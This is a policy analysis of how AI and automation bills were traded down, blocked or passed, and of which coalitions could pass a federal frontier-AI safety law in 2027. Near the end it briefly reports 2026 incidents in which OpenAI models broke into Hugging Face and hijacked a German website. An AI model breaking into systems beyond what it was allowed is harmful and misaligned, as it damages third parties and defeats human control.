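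Local powers survived best, probably because they have defenders in both state capitals and Congress. The 2026 SELF DRIVE Act on cars, which is not in the table, would override state rules, and every Democrat on the subcommittee voted against it (Legis1, *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*, 2026). Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, withdrew her co-sponsorship and voted no (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

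These counts are a poor guide to the next bill. The twelve contests are not a random sample, because the table includes only measures that changed. They are also not independent, since Newsom decided five of them and New York copied California. Some of the counts are also very small. For example, audits were dropped in two cases out of two, but that would happen one time in four even if legislatures dropped them only half the time. In 2026 Newsom signed a law that does require child-safety audits of companion chatbots.

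A bill's starting text is also an unreliable baseline for measuring what was traded away. Sponsors may include provisions they expect to give up, which makes the losses look worse than they were. They may also leave out provisions they know would keep the bill from passing, and those losses don't show up in a comparison with the final law.

### What sponsors get in return

Sponsors who give up a duty often get a disclosure rule in its place. In August 2024, Wiener agreed to drop a proposed Frontier Model Division that would have received developers' safety plans and audit reports. Developers would instead have published them with redactions, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote while working for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The same amendments limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, and replaced a duty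 of "reasonable assurance" with the easier "reasonable care". Some amendments made the bill stricter, such as binding rules for auditors and penalties for lying in a report. Newsom still vetoed the bill six weeks later.

New York's sponsors gained more from bargaining. The final terms require companies to report an incident when they reasonably believe one has happened, whereas Hochul's first offer covered only incidents that had definitely happened. Companies' safety plans must also explain how they will "handle" risks, a change from "approach" in Hochul's draft. That gives enforcement lawyers slightly stronger grounds for a case, though much weaker grounds than a ban on release would have.

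Unions usually receive advisory seats, as in California's AI safety law, or seats and training money, as in the federal highway bill. Opponents give up little by agreeing to these terms, because advisory panel members can argue for a rule but not impose it.

D.C.'s robotaxi bill offered more than most such bills. According to Rogers, it would have let city officials limit remote operators' hours and the number of cars each one oversees. Half of the money left after running costs would have gone to public transit, and for three years the rest would have been split between retraining drivers and transport for disabled people. The November text gave companies twelve hours to report a crash instead of eight.

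Carve-outs and later deadlines go to groups that might otherwise fight the bill, as in Colorado's deal with insurers and the lighter rules for small railroads. Delay may be the most valuable concession to opponents because it gives them time to reopen the whole law, as with Colorado's AI Act, which never took effect.

### Whether groups look after their own

A cynical reading of the table is that each group defends the provisions that serve its own members and gives up those that protect everyone else. Several cases fit. Britain's insurers got a clear right to recover money from manufacturers, while a blind member of the House of Lords proposed a general access standard that did not become law. Colorado's insurers got their exemption, and nobody with comparable influence defended the job applicants the duty of care would have protected. In California's AI law, labor's seats on the public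 computing panel survived the amendments that removed the audits.

Three cases count against the cynical reading:

- **The federal highway bill.** The Teamsters praised a bill that left out a general operator requirement, which is the provision that would do most for their own members.
- **The 2018 Senate bill on self-driving cars.** The trial lawyers won the arbitration language they wanted and then opposed the bill, citing the rights of passengers and other road users. They may have had unstated reasons, but a group that cared only about arbitration would have taken the deal.
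- **The warehouse quota law.** The injury standard would have protected the workers the Teamsters were trying to organize. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote in August 2021 that the standard was now its main reason for opposing the bill, and the sponsors gave it up within weeks.

The warehouse case is less clear than the other two. Most Amazon workers were not Teamsters, and the surviving provisions are useful to a union organizer because they give workers a right to their own speed data and protect them from retaliation. The Los Angeles Times quoted Kaoosji, whose group helped write the bill, as saying injury rates showed "there's a lot we need to do". He called the law a first step.

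How much a provision would have cost companies explains more of the table than whom it would have benefited. Sponsors gave up the injury standard, the general driver rule and the release bans because those would have cost companies the most, and because the sponsors preferred a weaker law to none. A group that refuses to compromise may lose its bill. In Colorado, Polis's office suggested limiting the truck driver rule to cases such as oversized vehicles, school buses and hazardous loads, but the bill's backers refused (Miami Herald's *Gov. Jared Polis' first vetoes of year include social media warrants bill* (2026)). Polis then vetoed the bill.

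In the same month, the Teamsters' president praised a federal bill with a very similar short list of vehicles. The two positions are consistent because the federal list would be a minimum that states could exceed, while in Colorado the short list would have been all the union got.

### What research on lobbying adds

*Lobbying and Policy Change*, the 2009 book by Baumgartner and colleagues, chose its cases at random. The researchers sampled organizations from the lobbying reports filed with Congress, so the most active organizations were the most likely to be picked. They asked a lobbyist at each one to name the most recent federal issue they had dealt with. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. Between 1999 and 2002 the researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. They grouped everyone involved into 214 sides according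 to the outcome each wanted, and followed the issues for about four years.

Policy had not changed on almost seven issues in ten after two years, or on six in ten after four. Money explained little of this, partly because there were usually rich organizations on both sides. One side had far greater resources on only nineteen issues. That side won on six of the seven issues where it was defending existing policy, and got some change on five of the twelve where it wanted change.

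The President's position mattered more than money. Defenders of existing policy had an estimated 88 percent chance of keeping it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29 percent chance if it was. This fits what happened to the two-person crew mandate after Trump endorsed it.

In the sample, business and labor opposed each other on eleven issues, and business won nine. Coalitions that included citizen groups did better, winning seven of sixteen issues against business. These numbers are small, but they give unions a reason to look for partners outside the labor movement.

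When policy did change in the ninety-eight cases, the change was more than twice as likely to be large as modest, whereas most of the twelve measures in the table shrank. Part of this discrepancy comes from different baselines. Baumgartner and colleagues measured change mainly against the old policy, so automatic train braking would probably count as a large change even though it came years late. The table compares each law with the strictest version proposed. It also leaves out federal issues on which policy never changed, so it exaggerates how often sponsors get anything.

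Yackee (2010) mostly admired the study but wanted to know more about what causes policy to change. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014), citing work by the political scientist Martin Gilens, argued that the total money on each side can cancel out while the few most entrenched groups still get their way. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues revisit the same issues to see whether the winners are still winning.

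There is less research on AI law, and some of it covers an earlier stage than the bargaining over clauses. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines which ideas about AI dominated six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, and *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studies how public comments bring evidence to regulators.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) comes closer to explaining the table. It makes Wilson's point about concentrated costs and adds that more detailed rules require regulators to know more, and that this knowledge goes out of date as the industry changes. That is a reason to replace a standard with a disclosure rule even without lobbying. It is a weaker reason to drop audits, because regulators can use them to get that knowledge.

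### Why blocking is easier than enacting

Opponents can block a bill by winning at any one veto point. Suppose a bill in Congress must get through six stages: a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, agreement on a single text, and the President's signature. If it has an 80 percent chance at each, its chance of becoming law is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 percent. Supporters can raise that to 33 percent by making one stage certain, but opponents can lower it to under 7 percent by cutting the chance at one stage to 20 percent.

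In practice, the stages are not independent, because a popular bill does well at all of them and leaders can skip some by attaching it to a must-pass bill. A bill with strong backing therefore often has better odds than this. The difference between the two sides remains, though, and opponents can still choose the stage that suits them. Five senators held up the 2018 bill on self-driving cars, a single council committee ended D.C.'s robotaxi bill, and governors stopped the truck driver bills. According to Axios' *Colorado Gov. Jared Polis vetoes bills to regulate tech industry* (2026), Polis signed 436 bills that year and vetoed twelve, and at least five of those vetoes favored the technology industry.

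Veto points also make the cuts accumulate, because each person who can stop a bill can ask for something, and sponsors rarely win back what they have already given up. The warehouse bill's sponsors made one set of cuts for the Chamber and another for moderates. Defenders of existing policy don't have to bargain like this, and they are easier to hold together because they all want the same thing. In the ninety-eight federal cases they almost always formed a single side, while on twenty-two issues the advocates of change split into rival camps.

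Unions also have an advantage when existing law is on their side, because they only need to block a change. In Massachusetts, the governor's economic development bill was originally going to include a provision legalizing driverless taxi services. The governor's office dropped it after labor leaders, including some from the App Drivers Union, met with the state's economic development secretary, according to *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026), which relies on Boston Globe reporting. That took far less effort than the Teamsters' years of work on truck bills in California, which produced no law.

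Blocking works only while nobody can change the rule another way, as California's motor vehicle department did for driverless trucks. Industry sometimes needs a new law itself. In 2015 the railroads had to get their extension through every veto point, and they succeeded by warning that they would otherwise stop some services.

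## Who could pass or block an AI safety law in Congress

AI companies are in much the same position as the railroads in 2015. Only Congress can override the state laws they dislike, so they have to get a bill past every veto point themselves. The Senate rejected their most direct attempt 99 to 1.

### The Senate vote of July 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, points out that such a moratorium differs from preemption because it only pauses state power and requires no federal standard.

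Supporters of a ban on state AI regulation put it in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority. But the Byrd rule excludes provisions that have no real effect on the budget. To satisfy the rule, the Senate Commerce Committee turned the ban into a condition on broadband grants, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. States would have had to refrain from regulating AI to receive the money.

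Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version of the ban with the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas. She then abandoned the deal and offered an amendment to delete the ban. The Senate adopted the amendment on July 1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting no.

The vote margin overstates the opposition to the ban. Cruz voted for the amendment too, presumably because the ban was already going to fail. The groups outside the Senate are better evidence of opposition. Seventeen Republican governors and forty attorneys general from both parties had written against the ban, and children's advocates, unions and AI safety groups had campaigned against it.

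The opponents of the 2025 ban on state AI rules agreed on little else. The governors and attorneys general were defending their own powers. Blackburn wanted to protect children online and preserve a Tennessee law against AI copies of musicians' voices. Most Democrats wanted federal rules as well as state ones. Blackburn, who wrote the amendment, has since drafted a bill that would override state AI rules while letting people sue developers, so even she objected to the terms of the 2025 ban more than to preemption.

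### Preemption after the vote

Republican leaders tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws through the annual defense bill. In *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states* (Whitford, 2025), James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, called preemption without a federal standard "legislative malpractice". Republican states objected too. In *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead*, a forecast for the think tank Third Way, Whittaker called preemption the Republican Party's biggest internal divide on technology, because Republican states had written their own rules.

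In December, Republican leaders dropped from the defense bill a provision that would have blocked state AI laws. Senate majority leader John Thune said "both sides are kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The story also cites a Forbes account of a $150 million lobbying fight over the issue.

President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told two White House advisers to recommend a uniform federal framework, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025). An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so its effect on those laws depends on lawsuits like the one the department joined against Colorado's AI Act.

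Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to sponsor a bill that included preemption. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic revealed how well its Mythos model could hack. They published a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4, 2026.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a bargain in which federal law would, for three years, override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, though the text does not distinguish that from preempting them. In return, developers with revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks much like those California requires,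 and would face penalties of up to $1 million a day, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

The draft got a hostile reception. Brad Carson, president of the AI safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the override a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. The leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) listed industry, civil society and labor groups among the opponents, but still described the draft as the best chance yet of federal action.

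On July 23 the sponsors introduced the part on advanced models separately, as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Hashim and Irwin reported in Transformer that many Democrats still considered it a nonstarter because it overrode state laws, and that party leaders resented Trahan for proposing it without them (*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026).

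In November Trahan published a revised version that sets a federal floor and lets states go further. Neither Obernolte nor any other Republican has joined it. The earlier version, which preempted state laws, had three Republican sponsors, but Democratic leaders were hostile to it. This comparison is the best available test of how preemption affects support, though not a clean one, because Trahan also made other changes, such as adding a category of risk from AI that improves itself.

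### The three proposals of late 2026

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier models, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The comparison below comes mainly from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
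| Approval before release | No licensing, and no binding federal safety standards | Required for advanced models | Models must meet federal standards |
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Government can block a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Liability | In Trahan's separate CLAIM Act | No special regime reported | Developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties |
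| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |
| Delay | No long delay reported | No long delay reported | Emergency orders almost at once, most other rules after 18 months |
| Status | Text published in November | Introduced December 3 | Discussion draft of December 2, not introduced |

None of the three has passed a chamber. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

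The MONITOR Act's licensing rule is the strictest on paper, but Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act would regulate more of what developers do internally. Its regulator could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require a set level of human oversight, which might allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

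Most of the SAFE AI Act's rules would take effect eighteen months after it passed. If Congress passed it in the middle of 2027, which would be fast, they would begin around the end of 2028, after the next presidential election. Lobbyists used a similar delay to get Colorado's AI Act replaced, and companies could use this one the same way while also waiting for a friendlier president.

### Where the groups stand

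*Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the leaders of all the major AI companies called in September for slower development and urgent federal legislation. The clearest evidence of what one of these companies would accept is a confidential draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control.

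Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would still have to persuade a federal court to block a model. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the judge would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but would not be told to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. Outside evaluators could certify themselves. The draft would also override state frontier AI laws and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

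It is reasonable to want a judge involved, since a president could use a blocking power to punish a company for other reasons. But under the draft, the regulator could not set standards for evaluators or models, and states could not set them instead. Anthropic called its proposals sensible. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

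Safety groups split over the original FRONTIER Act. The consumer group Public Knowledge called it the best proposal so far, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Fathom praised its "competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Fathom has an interest in such a market, since it had hoped to become a certifier under the California bill it sponsored. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the June draft's attention to loss of control but said it did not justify overriding the states.

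Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that labor opposed the June draft even though it would have made companies disclose mass layoffs caused by AI. Unions have won their AI rules in state legislatures and have reason to distrust any federal override, though this one would have left state laws on AI use in place. Trial lawyers have backed the AI LEAD Act, which would let victims sue developers. Coverage of the frontier bills includes no position from the trial lawyers' association, insurers or disability groups. Insurers and disability groups may see little in these bills for their members, since audits and blocking powers don't determine who pays a claim or who can use a product.

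### The votes in 2027

Democrats won the House and will control both chambers from January. Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026) puts their Senate majority at 51 to 49 or better. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, so with 51 Democrats a safety bill would need nine Republicans, almost one in five. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate, including sixteen Republicans, and 290 in the House. A budget bill would avoid the filibuster, but safety standards would run into the Byrd rule much as the 2025 moratorium did.

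Blocking a bill is far easier than passing one. Any 41 senators can sustain a filibuster, and a Democratic committee chair can stop a preemption bill by not taking it up. The main obstacle to a compromise is disagreement over whether federal law should override state AI laws. Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that calls for "constant oversight" of frontier models but does not address preemption. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute replied that there would be no compromise unless Cantwell got serious about overriding state laws.

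President Trump makes a safety law harder to pass. In September he dismissed the warnings about AI as a "SICK conspiracy". In early November he told reporters he did not mind guardrails, according to Reuters, but two weeks later Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Baumgartner and colleagues found that the odds favor existing policy when the administration does not push for change. Trump has changed his mind quickly before, for instance on train crews, but he did that to win union voters before an election, and he has no election of his own ahead.

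### What the campaign money achieved

Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million from the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out in 2025 to discourage politicians from regulating AI. By mid-October 2026 it had spent $28.4 million, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). It had raised nothing in the previous quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected, and Conway's spokesman said Conway regretted giving.

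More than a quarter of the spending, $8.2 million, went to opposing Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so the industry may have removed a skilled opponent without gaining a vote. The committee also spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

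Safety groups spent money too. Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million opposing candidates that Leading the Future supported, a new group called Tomorrow Together announced $4 million, and Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener for Congress. These sums total about $8 million. The count is incomplete, but it does not show safety groups outspending the industry, whatever the momentum in October. The figures come from Transformer, whose writers openly favor stronger rules, and they stop before the last weeks of the campaign.

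The main effect of the campaign spending may have been to make each side expect the other to spend. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith 2026, Lawfare) says that AI was rarely a headline issue in the campaign, which makes it hard to read the result as voters' judgment of any bill.

### AI companies with safety groups

AI companies and safety groups together produced California's SB 53, and they could write most of a federal bill. The companies would ask for one national rule and a high bar for government intervention. Safety groups would want qualified auditors and a regulator that can update its standards and stop a model. In a plausible bargain, federal law would temporarily override state laws on frontier AI, but no other state laws, in return for licensed auditors and emergency orders that take effect before a court reviews them. The bargain would probably leave out the SAFE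 AI Act's liability rules and limits on the pace of development, because they would cost the companies most.

Such a bill would most likely stop in Cantwell's committee. She left preemption out of her own framework, so as chair she has little reason to schedule the bill for the companies' benefit. Many House Democrats feel the same way about preemption.

That forecast could be wrong if states pass laws strict enough that companies want Congress to act. California's legislature is considering mandatory shutdown plans, and the state's next governor may sign bills that Newsom would not. Companies facing several strict state laws would offer much larger concessions for a federal override than those in Anthropic's draft. Safety groups might then prefer one strong federal law, especially since state laws reach out-of-state developers less reliably. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* already describes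 a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, though companies find that requirement the easiest to accept.

### Unions with child-safety groups and trial lawyers

These groups have worked together before, when they all supported California's 2025 law barring defendants from blaming the AI for harm. In Congress they would ask for a right to sue, limits on forced arbitration, human review of automated firing and freedom for states to do more. They would probably accept ordinary negligence instead of strict liability, and give up the AI LEAD Act's coverage of past harms. They could easily leave out rules on catastrophic risk, because no union members or injured clients depend on those rules.

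Organized labor can block almost any bill that strips the states of power, since few Democrats in a narrow majority want to fight the unions. Passing a bill is harder, and the filibuster is the worst obstacle. Even with Josh Hawley as a Republican sponsor, unions would struggle to find nine Republican senators willing to vote against the Chamber of Commerce's position, and every industry that uses AI would have a reason to oppose new lawsuits.

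Child safety is the best reason to doubt this pessimism. Even the original FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft exempted state child-safety laws from preemption, which suggests that politicians don't want to be seen voting against child safety. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. A federal law on chatbots and children might well get sixty votes in the Senate. But it could pass without addressing frontier models, and leaders could then claim to have dealt with AI.

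### Populists of both parties

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, both on the left, have announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Moran's kill-switch bill comes from the Republican side of the House. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee until January, says he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". In polling cited by Hashim and colleagues, 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and 17 percent of Trump voters and 17 percent of Harris voters thought it almost certain.

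Supporters of an AI safety law will probably demand a ban or a pause, then concede the ban. A ban would probably die in committee. Republicans could much more easily support an emergency power to shut down a dangerous model, and all three December proposals already include some power to block models. A bill with that emergency power could get further than a ban, but a president who sees the worry about AI as a conspiracy could veto it, and there is no sign that sixteen Republican senators would vote to override him.

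Populists can point out that experts underestimated them in 2025, when Republican governors and left-wing Democrats together defeated the moratorium on state AI laws. But they only had to agree to block a proposal. Polls measure worry about AI, and legislators who share that worry would still have to agree on which agency could order a shutdown, what would trigger the order and whether a court would review it. Sanders and Moran have given no public sign that they agree on those details.

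### A broad deal on a must-pass bill

The highway bill is a possible model for such a deal. It kept Teamsters and truck developers together by giving each something and leaving most state laws in place. An AI version might give companies a narrow override of state laws with an expiry date, give safety groups audits and emergency orders, give unions layoff notices and training money, and let states keep their laws on children and on how people use AI. The parties would compromise mainly on timing and the pace of development. Trial lawyers would probably have to drop some demands too, as they did when ride platforms won limits on their liability in the highway bill.

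An AI safety law could be attached to a renewal of the 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. Congress has struggled to renew that law for long, and the June draft would have extended it through fiscal 2035. The annual defense bill is the other obvious choice, partly because vetoing it is politically risky. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, in part because it did not repeal legal protections for online platforms, and Congress overrode him.

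A deal like this could fail in the private talks among congressional leaders, where one leader or committee chair can refuse the whole AI title to protect the rest of the bill. That is roughly what happened to preemption in the 2025 defense bill and to the self-driving car bill in 2018. LawAI judged in late 2025 that the preemption push would most likely end without a deal because it would be so hard to satisfy industry and the other groups. A 2027 bill might do better because it would offer the states and safety groups a federal standard, while those earlier attempts offered them almost nothing in return. Of the four alliances, this one has the best chance of passing a law that covers frontier models, though its chance of doing so before the 2028 election is probably less than even.

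### What a disaster could change

The AI incidents of 2026 partly tested how Congress responds to AI failures. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that summer, and in early September Reuters reported that other OpenAI models had hijacked a German website in May. Nobody died in either incident. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, found the Senate in recess and most members occupied with other things. By December, legislators had proposed three bills that would grant real powers, so the incidents probably changed what they were willing to propose, but they have not yet changed how anyone voted.

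A deadly accident would do more, but it would probably only speed up an existing bill, as the Chatsworth train crash did. The case for a bill would be strongest if, for example, a developer had skipped an outside test that would have caught the problem. Audits and blocking powers would then be hard to resist, and supporters would have bill text ready. If the model came from a small company or foreign developer that the current bills don't cover, the accident would be a weaker argument for them, and opponents would say so.

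Congress might also respond to a disaster in ways that safety groups would not like. After September 11, it rescued insurers as well as tightening security. A president who wanted to be seen responding could act without Congress, and Trump's AI task force has already given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Such orders are quick, but the next president can cancel them, and nervous legislators have a reason to wait if the government already seems to be acting. A disaster could matter most by changing Trump's own position, because his support would bring Republican votes that no coalition of outside groups can now deliver.
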